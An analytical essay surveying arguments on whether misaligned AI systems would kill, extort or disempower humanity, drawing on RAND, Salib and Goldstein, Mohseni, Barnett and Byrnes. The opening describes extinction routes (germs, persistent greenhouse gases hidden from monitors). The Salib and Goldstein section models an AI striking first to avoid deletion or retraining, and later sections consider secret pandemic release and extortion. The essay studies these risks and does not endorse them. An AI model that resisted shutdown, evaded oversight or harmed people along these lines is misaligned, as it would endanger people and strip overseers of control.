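Diseases are more dangerous, though a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to rebuild the population. The team concluded that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI system would have to reach them another way.

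Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to organise this production without international monitors noticing.

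Vermeer's article lists four requirements for an AI system to carry out any of these plans. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society collapsed. The last is close to self-sufficiency, which AI systems don't yet have. The team thought an attempt would fail if any requirement was unmet, but that someone could plausibly build an AI system that met all four, perhaps without meaning to.

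The Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a system that had already taken control would be in no hurry. It could force some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides show that this doesn't require advanced technology. This is a good answer to the point about scattered survivors, because an AI system with unlimited time could keep looking for them. But it assumes that the system has already taken control of the world and can keep it, and RAND considers gaining that control a large part of the difficulty.

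RAND's findings are only mildly reassuring about war, because an AI system that wanted resources would only need to stop people from interfering, not kill every isolated community. Scattered survivors without industry could do little to a well-defended data centre.

### Soldiers can refuse orders

The hostile AI systems discussed so far fight for their own goals. Automated forces also make it easier for people to use AI for violence against other people. Both sides in such a conflict are human, but one has better machines. Those machines do exactly what their commanders want, so making them more obedient would not help the victims.

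At present, anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs the help of many others. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each is 95% likely to go along with it, and any one of them could stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is about 0.6%. If software replaces 95 of them, the chance that the other five all go along is about 77%.

Real officers watch each other and fear punishment, so they don't decide independently, and human soldiers have obeyed orders to commit atrocities. The real check is therefore weaker than the calculated one. But leaders know that troops may refuse, and this can stop them from giving some orders.

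Remote control does not remove the check that soldiers provide by being able to refuse orders, because drone pilots can refuse them too. But it lets fewer people do more of the killing. A group trying to take over a country would also have to occupy buildings and control streets, and Ukraine's experience suggests that robots can't yet hold ground without soldiers. Autonomous weapons that could hold ground on their own would remove much of the need for people willing to follow the group's orders.

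Engineers could try to build machines that refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers who might refuse such orders. But a machine that can disobey its commander needs good judgment about when to do so, and one that had learned the wrong goals might refuse a lawful order to stand down. A military that fears this may prefer machines that always obey, which would make a coup easier.

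### Do states serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose some of their influence over governments if states stopped needing them. People have influence partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this need helped to bring about public education and wider political rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and so can't mistreat them or the groups they come from too badly.

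AI could weaken each of these connections. If AI systems produced most of the income, the state could tax their profits and would have less reason to invest in its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live off oil revenue and can give less attention to what their people want. Automated police and armies would make it easier to put down a revolt, and better surveillance could stop one before it began. Elections might continue while the government became less and less responsive to voters.

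Machines can replace soldiers without anyone planning it, because states compete with each other and one that insists on human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't. Ukraine, for example, has good reason to use robots, since a larger enemy threatens it and every journey a robot makes can spare soldiers a very dangerous one. Even when an army has excellent reasons for each step, it can end up needing its people far less.

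People could remain well off but have little say in decisions. At the extreme, they could struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems can use land and energy more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction without any AI system launching an attack.

A critic can question whether states serve people because they need them. Many governments pay for the care of people who will never work or fight again, while rulers who badly needed labour have often got it through slavery or forced service. A state that needs people has a reason to keep them productive, but not necessarily to treat them well. But these examples don't settle the question, because pensioners and disabled people live in states that still need most other citizens. The history of groups that lost their usefulness, including the soldiers of mass armies, is a better test.

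I think a more serious objection is that people still have influence now and can use it before it fades. Voters could demand laws that keep human officers in command of automated forces, or that require several independent bodies to approve the use of those forces inside the country. They could also secure a share of the income from AI. If such protections were strong enough, people's safety would not depend on their being useful.

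Kulveit and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the economy, culture and the state could keep each other in check. They reply that these systems can just as easily make each other worse, since companies can use their money to influence both laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They add that using one system to correct another may leave the first more vulnerable, and that the same incentives to replace people apply to all three.

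This shows that safeguards can fail, but failure isn't inevitable. Many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the tobacco industry's campaign, but they still depended on their citizens' work, taxes and cooperation when they did. Protections against an automated state would therefore probably have to be in place before that dependence ends.

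## Does trade with people give AI systems a reason for peace?

An AI system would have a selfish reason to keep the peace if it expected to earn more from years of trade with people than from defeating them once. This would be true even if people could barely fight back. Legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also applied the bargaining model to AI, make this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have.

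### Why both sides attack when they can't trade

Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and the courts and police would support the owner. The owner also has a reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. A misaligned system that expects to be replaced has a reason to attack first. It might attack people in general, because anyone could help the owner shut it down.

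Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and an AI system as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For people, attacking includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 for each side | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **People ignore the AI system** | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 for each side |

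Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if they ignore each other. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and only their order matters at this stage. They assume that a surprise attack brings the attacker a large gain and that a war in which both sides attack wastes the most. They accept that the real situation might be a different game, in which peace would be easier. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

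In this game, threatening to punish an AI system for attacking adds no deterrence if it already expects people to delete it. A treaty in which both sides promise not to attack doesn't help either, because no court would remain to enforce it if one side attacked and won.

A simple right not to be deleted does a little better. In an earlier draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein suppose that people still make the AI system work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, while people get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone, which would get them 3,000.

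But the arrangement is fragile. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to ignore the system, which could then attack them. The system would also have little reason to trust the promise, because everything it gained from the right would come out of people's share.

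### How repeated trade could outweigh a victory

Both sides gain from trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 1 if they do nothing and 3 if they trade. Without contracts, the buyer can get 5 by taking the goods and not paying, which leaves the seller with 0, so a sensible seller won't deliver. If the seller can sue under a contract, cheating brings the buyer only 2, and both sides prefer an honest trade.

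Ordinary courts could enforce deals between people and AI systems because each one is small. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Under present law, however, the people it dealt with could refuse to provide the computing time, and its owner could take whatever it received.

Trade can be worth more than war because a side can trade repeatedly but can win the war only once. If each trade earns each side 3 and the prize for winning the war is 5,000, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking.

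This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would in general just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is true only up to a point. Suppose that after every trade there is a 0.1% chance that trading stops for an unrelated reason. Each side can then expect 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000, so attacking is better no matter how long the relationship could last. For peace to be better, the chance of stopping would have to be below 0.06% per trade. This need not be a serious problem, since real AI systems could make billions of trades, but the incentive for peace depends on the total value of future trade rather than the number of deals.

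Salib and Goldstein also note that peace depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, neither would have future gains to protect after it. Each would then expect an attack at that point and have a reason to attack a little earlier. An AI system building its own mines and robots might be able to predict roughly when it would stop needing to trade.

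War remains possible even when there is plenty of trade to come. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will trade. If trade would earn each side 6,000 in total, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. That threshold falls to about 17% if trade would earn each side 10,000. It rises to about 99.9% if trade would earn each side 5,001, so trade worth only slightly more than victory is a poor guarantee of peace.

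The game also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich trade makes the two sides. In reality, the winner of a later war could seize much of the wealth that trade had created. An attacker could also keep its past profits from trade, so only the loss of future gains would deter it.

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most powerful AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking them. Rights would make no difference to such a system. They think it would have to be very powerful. It would have to win so fast that people had no time even to destroy their own factories and power stations, or war would still harm it. It would also have to have no use for anything people could do, or it would still gain from trade.

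### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard argument that people could still have something to sell once AI systems are better at every task. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she would lose $500 in earnings by doing the return herself, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant. The accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns, which means that he gives up less by doing them than the lawyer would.

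The same can hold for an AI system. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including repairing its own computers. Suppose that one chip finds 100 primes in an hour, and that steering a robot through a repair also takes a chip-hour. A person needs ten hours for the same repair. If the person will do it in return for medicine that takes the AI system 0.4 chip-hours to design, the system gives up 40 primes instead of 100, a gain of 60.

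AI systems can gain from leaving some work to people because chip time is scarce and human work doesn't use it up. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. AI systems would do their most valuable work and leave the rest to people.

Smith also makes an exception for cases where energy can be turned into more computing, since AI systems could then gain by starving people to make more AI. In the example, suppose the land and energy needed to feed, house and heat a person for those ten hours could instead support enough chips to find 150 primes. The AI system would then give up 150 primes to save 100 by employing the person. It can't solve this by offering lower pay, because the person still needs food, housing and heat.

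Salib and Goldstein accept this exception. They add that a powerful AI system might help build fusion reactors, after which energy would no longer be scarce. But a system with an insatiable goal would use the extra energy to run more chips and keep building until something else ran short, which could be land that people also need.

Smith's argument therefore seems strongest while chips are hard to make. At present, nobody can quickly turn farmland into a data centre full of new chips. Once AI systems could build their own chip factories, they could convert land, energy and materials into computing. They would also be close to self-sufficient by then, so the case for trade would weaken when people most needed it.

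A comparative advantage can be too small to live on, as it was for horses. There was always some job that a horse could do at the lowest opportunity cost, but that work was worth less than the horse's pasture. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

### What would the work pay?

According to Mohseni's summary, economic studies by Pascual Restrepo (2025) and by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) find that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. If $30 of computing can do what a person does in an hour, no employer will pay the person more than $30 for that hour. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the limit drops to $3.

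This is consistent with Smith. If computing stays scarce, its price stays high, and so does the limit on wages. Someone whose hour of work replaces $200 of computing could still be well paid in a fully automated economy. How much those wages buy depends on the price of computing relative to food, housing and energy. People would struggle to afford these if computing became cheap while AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

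Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because when some goods become very cheap to produce, the parts of the economy that still rely on slow human work can take a growing share of spending. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as shares of the economy in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. But this effect protects people only in work that machines can't do cheaply, and full automation leaves no such work.

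People could also live on what they own. They could sell resources to AI systems, although Salib and Goldstein observe that this trade ends once the systems have bought what they want. Renting out land and power stations would bring in continuing payments. But an AI system that rents a power station could save the rent by seizing it, so renting gives the system a reason for peace only if it would lose a lot by seizing the station.

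### How independent can an AI system become before trade fails?

Mohseni's model links the value of trade directly to how much an AI system needs people. It has one unit of resources, of which people get a share x and the AI system gets the rest. In the basic version, the system doesn't care about people and gives them resources only when it profits from doing so. The result depends on four quantities:

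- **θ (theta)** is the AI system's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing. Dependence is 1 − θ.
- **x̄** is the share of resources that sustains human work, along with the institutions and infrastructure behind it. If people get less than this, the AI system's productivity drops to the fraction θ.
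- **x_h** is the share people need to be as well off as they were before advanced AI.
- **γ (gamma)** is the cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI system could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

Mohseni gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can match their old payoff with a smaller share, x_h. The payoffs match when sx = 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they need only a fifth of them (x_h = 0.2).

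The condition for trade to benefit both sides can be derived as follows. Let the AI system's output be 1 when it uses all the resources at full productivity.

1. Without people, the AI system has all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity, so it produces θ.
2. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces 1 − x. This is better than θ only if x is smaller than 1 − θ.
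3. If it gives people something less than x̄, it loses their work as well as the resources and produces θ(1 − x), which is less than θ. It would do better to give them nothing.
4. People are better off than before AI only if x is larger than x_h.
5. A share that benefits both must therefore be at least x̄, larger than x_h and smaller than 1 − θ. Such a share exists only if θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h), where max means the larger of the two.

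This condition does not depend on the AI system's capability. A system that is a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much both with and without people, so the comparison does not change. In this model, greater capability threatens trade only if it also makes the system more independent.

Suppose x̄ = 0.1 and s = 5, so x_h = 0.2. Trade can then leave people better off than before AI only if θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.5, the AI system would produce 0.5 alone. If it gave people 0.3 of the resources, it would produce 0.7, and people would also be better off than before AI. At θ = 0.85, it would produce 0.85 alone and would never give people more than 0.15, which is too little to make them as well off as they were before AI.

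When trade is not enough to keep the peace, people need to be able to impose costs on the AI system. If bargaining fails, the system gets θ − γ, so it will accept any share for people below 1 − θ + γ, provided that the share also sustains their work. At full independence this limit equals γ, the system's cost of conflict, so γ must exceed 0.2. If conflict would cost the system 0.15, it would keep 0.85 after fighting, so it would not settle for the 0.8 that remains after people get their 0.2. It would settle if conflict cost it 0.25, because fighting would leave it with only 0.75.

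| Independence θ | Upper limit on people's share from trade alone | Cost γ people must be able to impose to match the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | More than 0.05 |
| 0.95 | No trade | More than 0.15 |
| 1 | No trade | More than 0.2 |

Trade stops at θ = 0.9 in this example because, beyond that point, sustaining human work takes a tenth of the resources and adds less than a tenth to the AI system's output. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the system still gains from trade and so has a reason for peace, but people are worse off than they were before AI. An AI system can therefore have a reason for peace even when it no longer has a reason to treat people well, though only over a small range of θ here.

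Today's AI systems are at the safe end of this scale. They could not keep their own hardware running for long without people, so θ is close to zero for the production of AI, and trade is worth nearly everything to them.

Economic growth would help because it lowers x_h. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 0.05 of them to match their old payoff. The limit on θ would then rise to 0.9, where x̄ = 0.1 would set the limit. Finding ways to sustain human work with fewer resources could raise the limit further. But the limit can never reach 1, since a fully independent system that cares nothing for people loses something on every unit it leaves them.

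### Who gets the gains from trade?

Even when some deal would benefit both sides, they may reach a different one. Mohseni shows that an AI system with enough bargaining power can leave people worse off than they were before AI, even if it depends on them completely. Bargaining power here includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer.

In the example, the AI system needs people to have a share of 0.1 so that they can keep working. That share gives them a payoff of about 0.39, or 62% of their payoff before AI. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half of their earlier payoff, because the system would outbid them for land and energy or take these by force, they would accept the 62%. If a breakdown would leave them with 80%, they would reject anything less, and the system would have to give them a share of about 0.14. In both cases people are worse off than before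 AI, even though the system can't produce anything without them.

Mohseni also traces an illustrative path along which the AI system gains independence and bargaining power together. On this path, the limit from the trade condition is θ = 0.67, but people fall below their baseline at about θ = 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of cases, but the bargain reached with an uncaring AI system benefited both in only 37%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that people won't necessarily get good terms just because AI systems need them.

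People would be in an even weaker position if they competed with each other. Suppose two regions can each do all the repair work an AI system needs, and either would drop to 50% of its former payoff without a deal. If one region asks for terms that would keep it at 90%, the other can offer to accept 85%. The first can then offer to accept 80%, and so on until the offers reach about 50%. The region that wins the contract then gains almost nothing over having no deal, however much the system needs the work.

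This result assumes that either region can do the whole job alone, so there are more willing suppliers than the AI system needs. There may well be such a surplus of most labour, because the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate are a small fraction of humanity, but not of the engineers who know how to keep a particular chip-making machine running. These engineers could demand much better terms, as could any group of suppliers that controlled something essential and bargained together.

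The success of people who control what an AI system depends on might not help anyone else. In one of Mohseni's calculations, these people are 5% of the population, and they stay above their pre-AI baseline until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95% would already need the AI system to care a good deal about them at θ = 0.5 to stay above theirs. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which seems reasonable for people who are easy to replace.

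If several AI systems competed for the same workers, they would bid up the workers' share to 1 − θ, the full value of what people add. But this value shrinks as the systems come to depend less on people, and bidding can't raise it. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might also agree not to bid against each other.

### Will people always find new tasks?

θ need not reach 1 if new tasks for people keep appearing. Mohseni cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo for this possibility, and history offers it some support, since earlier machines took over a great deal of work and people moved to jobs that had not existed before.

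People could stay useful in several ways. Salib and Goldstein suggest that training data for some tasks may be hard to get, that robots may remain worse than human hands at delicate work, and that AI systems may keep failing at odd tasks that nobody can predict. More speculatively, systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain things. Mohseni reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks people have a lasting advantage because they care about other people. This could keep many people employed as nurses, teachers or performers. But an AI system gains nothing when one person pays another for company, so such jobs don't give it a reason for peace.

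New tasks would also have to be valuable enough to keep people at their old standard. In the worked example, tasks that only people could do would have to account for more than 20% of the AI system's output. If they accounted for 5%, θ would be 0.95 and trade would already have stopped. People will plausibly always be useful for something, but it is much less certain that their work will always be worth a fifth of what an AI system produces.

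The model is probably too strict in assuming that an AI system must either sustain all of human society or get no help from people. In practice, a system could support only the people whose work it still needed. Feeding a few thousand specialists takes far less than a tenth of the world's resources, so trade could continue at a higher θ than the model allows, but it would do nothing for everyone else.

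Mohseni applies the same reasoning to Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Contracts support peace only while future trade is worth more than breaking them, and the gains from trade with people fall to zero as AI systems stop depending on them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, however, each trade always brings 3. Suppose instead that an AI system earns 3,000 from trade this year and that its gains halve every year as it becomes more independent. Trade will bring it 6,000 in total, so trading is better than attacking to gain 5,000. A year later, only 3,000 of that is left, so attacking is better. This assumes that an attack would still gain 5,000, but people whose work had lost most of its value might by then own much less worth taking.

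## Do people become less worth attacking as they lose influence?

An AI system that no longer needs people loses little by attacking them, but it may also gain little if people own and control little by then. Much like Salib and Goldstein, Barnett (2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts. In the comments on Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, debated how AI systems would treat people who had lost most of their influence.

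### The hunter-gatherer argument

Barnett argues that as people lose economic and political influence, AI systems will be more able to harm them but will have less reason to. A modern state could easily overpower today's hunter-gatherers, but they almost never obstruct anyone else's goals. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

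Barnett has also argued that AI systems could get rich more easily by lawful means than by violence. If they were much better than people at every job, they could sell their work on the open market and soon be far wealthier than people. They would then have no more need to steal from people than a billionaire has to rob someone on the minimum wage. Stealing might even be bad for AI systems, because each of them would rely on the same property rules for protection against the others. Barnett compares this to a government that could seize the savings of people over 80, but would leave everyone else wondering whether their own savings were safe.

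Younger people defend the savings of the old partly because they expect to be old themselves. AI systems don't expect to become human, which weakens the comparison. Barnett thinks AI systems may still protect weaker agents, since the systems will themselves become obsolete as newer ones arrive. Byrnes replies that if AI systems don't care about norms for their own sake, a rule lasts only as long as someone can enforce it against those who would gain by changing it, even when they form a large coalition. For example, AI systems could agree to respect each other's property but take everyone else's.

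### Secret harm and extortion

Byrnes doubts that property rights would keep AI systems from breaking the law. A system that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own property, but it might make even more if it can also start pandemics, since AI systems don't get sick.

In Byrnes's example, an AI system has a contract with people who manage their side of it badly. It could expect to double its wealth by releasing a germ that kills them, but it would have a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught would mean losing everything, releasing the germ gives it an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, which is more than it has if it does nothing.

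The bargaining model would normally predict a deal here, because both sides would be better off if people paid the system not to attack. But the system can't ask for payment without revealing its plan, and it may be too weak to threaten people openly even if it could attack in secret.

Barnett answers that in the near future a pandemic would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate, while later on people would matter too little to be worth killing. This is a reasonable account of what a typical AI system would do, but Byrnes's argument requires only one exception. If 1,000 AI systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of finding such an attack worthwhile, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%.

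A system strong enough to threaten people openly could demand payment instead of attacking. Byrnes points out that paying might not end the matter, because the same system or another could demand far more five minutes later. In the bargaining model, people will fight rather than accept less than they could expect from war. But each payment may weaken them, so that they expect less from war and will accept a worse deal.

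### Deals that shrink

Byrnes expects the deals to get worse for people over time, even without repeated threats. AI systems would lose less and risk less by going to war, and people would have less to offer them by staying alive.

Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability 0.9 and war would destroy 5% of all resources. The AI side can expect 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the resources from fighting, and people can expect 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Peace is still possible, but only if people get between 0.095 and 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. In Goldstein's even case, their share could lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

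| AI side's chance of winning | Share of resources that war destroys | Range for people's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 to 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | About 0.01 to 0.02 |

Byrnes describes the extreme case, in which AI systems offer people a painless death if they don't resist. Both sides would still prefer that to a fight, so it counts as a successful bargain.

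Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would create so much wealth. People might still get a comfortable retirement. Barnett admits to not fully defending this view, which depends on whether the economy grows faster than people's share of it falls. If the economy became 100 times as large and people got 9.5% of it, they would have 9.5 times as much as they have today, but if they got only 1%, they would have about the same.

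Land does not grow with the economy. One per cent of the world's land, divided among eight billion people, is just under 190 square metres each for housing, food and everything else. People could perhaps keep more land by giving up other things, such as minerals or resources in space, but only if the AI side valued those more than the land.

Byrnes also expects AI systems to work together, because they would all gain by taking what people own, and very capable, selfish systems should be able to agree to do so. Barnett doubts that AI systems would form a single side against people. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to stop untrusted AI systems from doing harm, joined the discussion in June 2025 and largely agreed with Byrnes. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop, since Barnett expects its capabilities to grow much more gradually and to be spread more widely.

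### How little would people have to own?

Barnett's argument works when the AI side already holds more than it can expect from war. In the case where it can expect 0.855, people who hold less than 0.145 of the resources are not worth attacking. If they hold 0.3, the AI side has only 0.7 and can gain by fighting or by threatening to.

But people would also do better by fighting if their share were below 0.095, even though they have only a one-in-ten chance of winning. Both sides prefer peace only while people's share is between these limits.

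If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and the damage from war falls to 0.01, people who hold 0.12 of the resources are no longer safe, because attacking is now worthwhile whenever people hold more than about 0.02. Losing influence thus protects people only if their property shrinks at least as fast as their ability to fight back. Hunter-gatherers meet this condition because they no longer hold most of the land that other people wanted. Losing influence would not protect a retired population that still owned the world's farmland and power stations.

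### Three motives for attack

Barnett's argument applies best to an AI system that would attack people because they threaten it. But an AI system might also attack people to take their resources or to stop them from building a rival AI.

An AI system might attack people to remove a threat. This motive depends on people's power, not on their usefulness. People whom no employer would hire could still be dangerous if they controlled missiles or the electricity supply. As they lose that power, this reason to attack them weakens.

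Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI system to win a conflict, whereas a much stronger one could spare them using less than a trillionth of its resources, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance that they would seriously inconvenience it. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), likewise expects more deaths if the AI systems that take over are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning without killing people. But he notes that weaker systems might also spare people to keep human allies for a while.

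An AI system that needs human workers loses their output if it takes the land that feeds them. Once it no longer needs them, that loss disappears, so the incentive to take people's resources grows as people become less useful, unless they also come to hold fewer resources.

Soares argues that an AI system could mine asteroids and also use the Earth's resources, even though there is far more energy and material in space. A system that is indifferent to people would have reason to use the Earth's living things for energy if it could get more energy from them than it spent collecting it.

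Christiano replies that killing people might increase the resources an AI system could eventually use by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay the system's expansion, but probably by closer to a month than a year. An AI system that cared even slightly about people might accept the delay and the lost resources, although one with an insatiable goal and no care for people would not.

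These estimates compare people's resources with everything an AI system might reach in the distant future. Early on, power stations and factories on Earth could be most of what it can use. The comparison also changes if AI systems fight each other, because growing a few days faster could give one system a much larger share of the total, even though AI systems as a whole would gain almost nothing. Both sides might take people's land and electricity even if people opposed neither. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

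**Preventing a rival AI.** Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another. Even if those people were harmless themselves, their next AI system might not be. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is weakest here, because hunter-gatherers can't build a rival to a modern state, while an unemployed engineer might still know how to train an AI system.

But besides knowledge, training a powerful system takes many chips and a lot of electricity. An AI system that controlled these wouldn't need to attack people to stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to set up monitoring that clever people couldn't evade. Another commenter replies that running several superintelligent AI police for each person would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses.

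The reply is convincing for an AI system that already runs the world's industry. It is less convincing for one that has just escaped human control, while people still own most of the chips and can start training a replacement. This motive for attacking people has little to do with their usefulness as workers, and it weakens only when they lose control of computing or the AI system becomes good at monitoring them. Killing people would not fully remove the threat, since other AI systems could also build rivals.

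### Would AI systems avoid or ignore people?

A more general case for peace comes from the way other unequal groups behave. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships:

- **Mutual benefit:** gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents.
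- **Avoidance:** people and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer usually finds it easier to move away than to fight.
- **Indifference:** people pay almost no attention to plankton.

Greater capability makes it easier for agents to destroy others, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them. Brennan-Marquez concludes that there is no reason to expect greater capability to make catastrophe more likely than in the past. For example, an AI system seeking more energy might seize the power grid, but it might also invent a better way to collect energy.

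This is a useful correction to the idea that a system able to destroy people would necessarily do so. But avoidance and indifference protect the weaker side for different reasons, and both can fail as people lose power. The stronger side has reason to avoid a fight that would hurt it, so a weaker side that can no longer retaliate loses much of this protection. Indifference protects plankton because people have little use for the particular water it floats in. As Brennan-Marquez acknowledges, indifference has not protected the plants and animals of rainforests, because people wanted the land.

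The number of species that get along is therefore weak evidence about people and AI systems. Most species that people ignore have nothing people want, whereas people own chips and power stations and live on land that could hold data centres and solar panels. Greater capability may also make it easier to avoid people and to destroy them, but by different amounts. An AI system can easily avoid people if it needs a mine in an empty desert, but it can't avoid them if it needs the ground under a city.

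Barnett also considers the comparison with wild animals, which people often kill without meaning to when they clear forests or build roads, because keeping the animals safe would take resources. Barnett expects people to do better than animals, partly because they can talk, plan, organise and make agreements even when their work is worth little. They might also improve their own abilities or upload their minds to computers, and so keep up with AI.

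People have an advantage over animals because they can negotiate. A farmer can't arrange for deer to move before a harvest, but an AI system could pay people to leave a piece of land instead of fighting them for it. People might still get a poor price, as in the shrinking deals. Improving people's abilities would make them more useful, but it would also make them stronger competitors and better at building rival AI systems, so the other motives for attack could return.

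Mohseni accepts that an AI system could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they have, and adds that a system with modest goals would need few resources to satisfy people who care only about what they consume. But people who also want to be able to correct the system would need it to care enough about them to accept correction.

### Harm without war

An AI system that wants people's resources can get them without attacking anyone, by paying more for land, energy and materials than people can afford. Byrnes compares this to Amazon putting small shops out of business, with AI systems leaving people no jobs that pay enough to live on. Even if AI systems had no right to own anything, the companies that own them could do the same on their behalf.

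Barnett explains how this could happen in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). The article uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. If AI systems can do any job, each new system adds to L. They can also build more capital, but they can't make more land.

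If a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, and labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage (what one more unit of labour adds to output) falls to about a quarter of its old level. Rent (what one more unit of land adds) rises about 250-fold. If technology then became four times as productive, wages would recover, but rents would be about 1,000 times as high as at the start, so an hour's wage would rent a thousandth as much land as before. Better farming could reduce the land each person needs, but only up to a point.

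Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below the cost of survival at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, says people may still do some tasks that aren't essential to growth, but the cost of computing would limit their pay.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to live very well on investments, rents and government payments, even if wages are low. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They think humanity could become a similar small elite with trillions of AI workers.

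But Qatari citizens also control the government, the police and the army, while the people in Barnett's hunter-gatherer argument have lost that kind of power. In that argument, people would be safe because they had little worth taking, but people in *Life after work* are comfortable because they own a great deal. Both can be true if the economy grows enough. If the economy were 1,000 times as large as today's, a 1% share would make people ten times as rich as they are now and might still be too small to fight over. They would find it much harder to keep a large share of the land, because its price would rise as AI systems found more uses for it.

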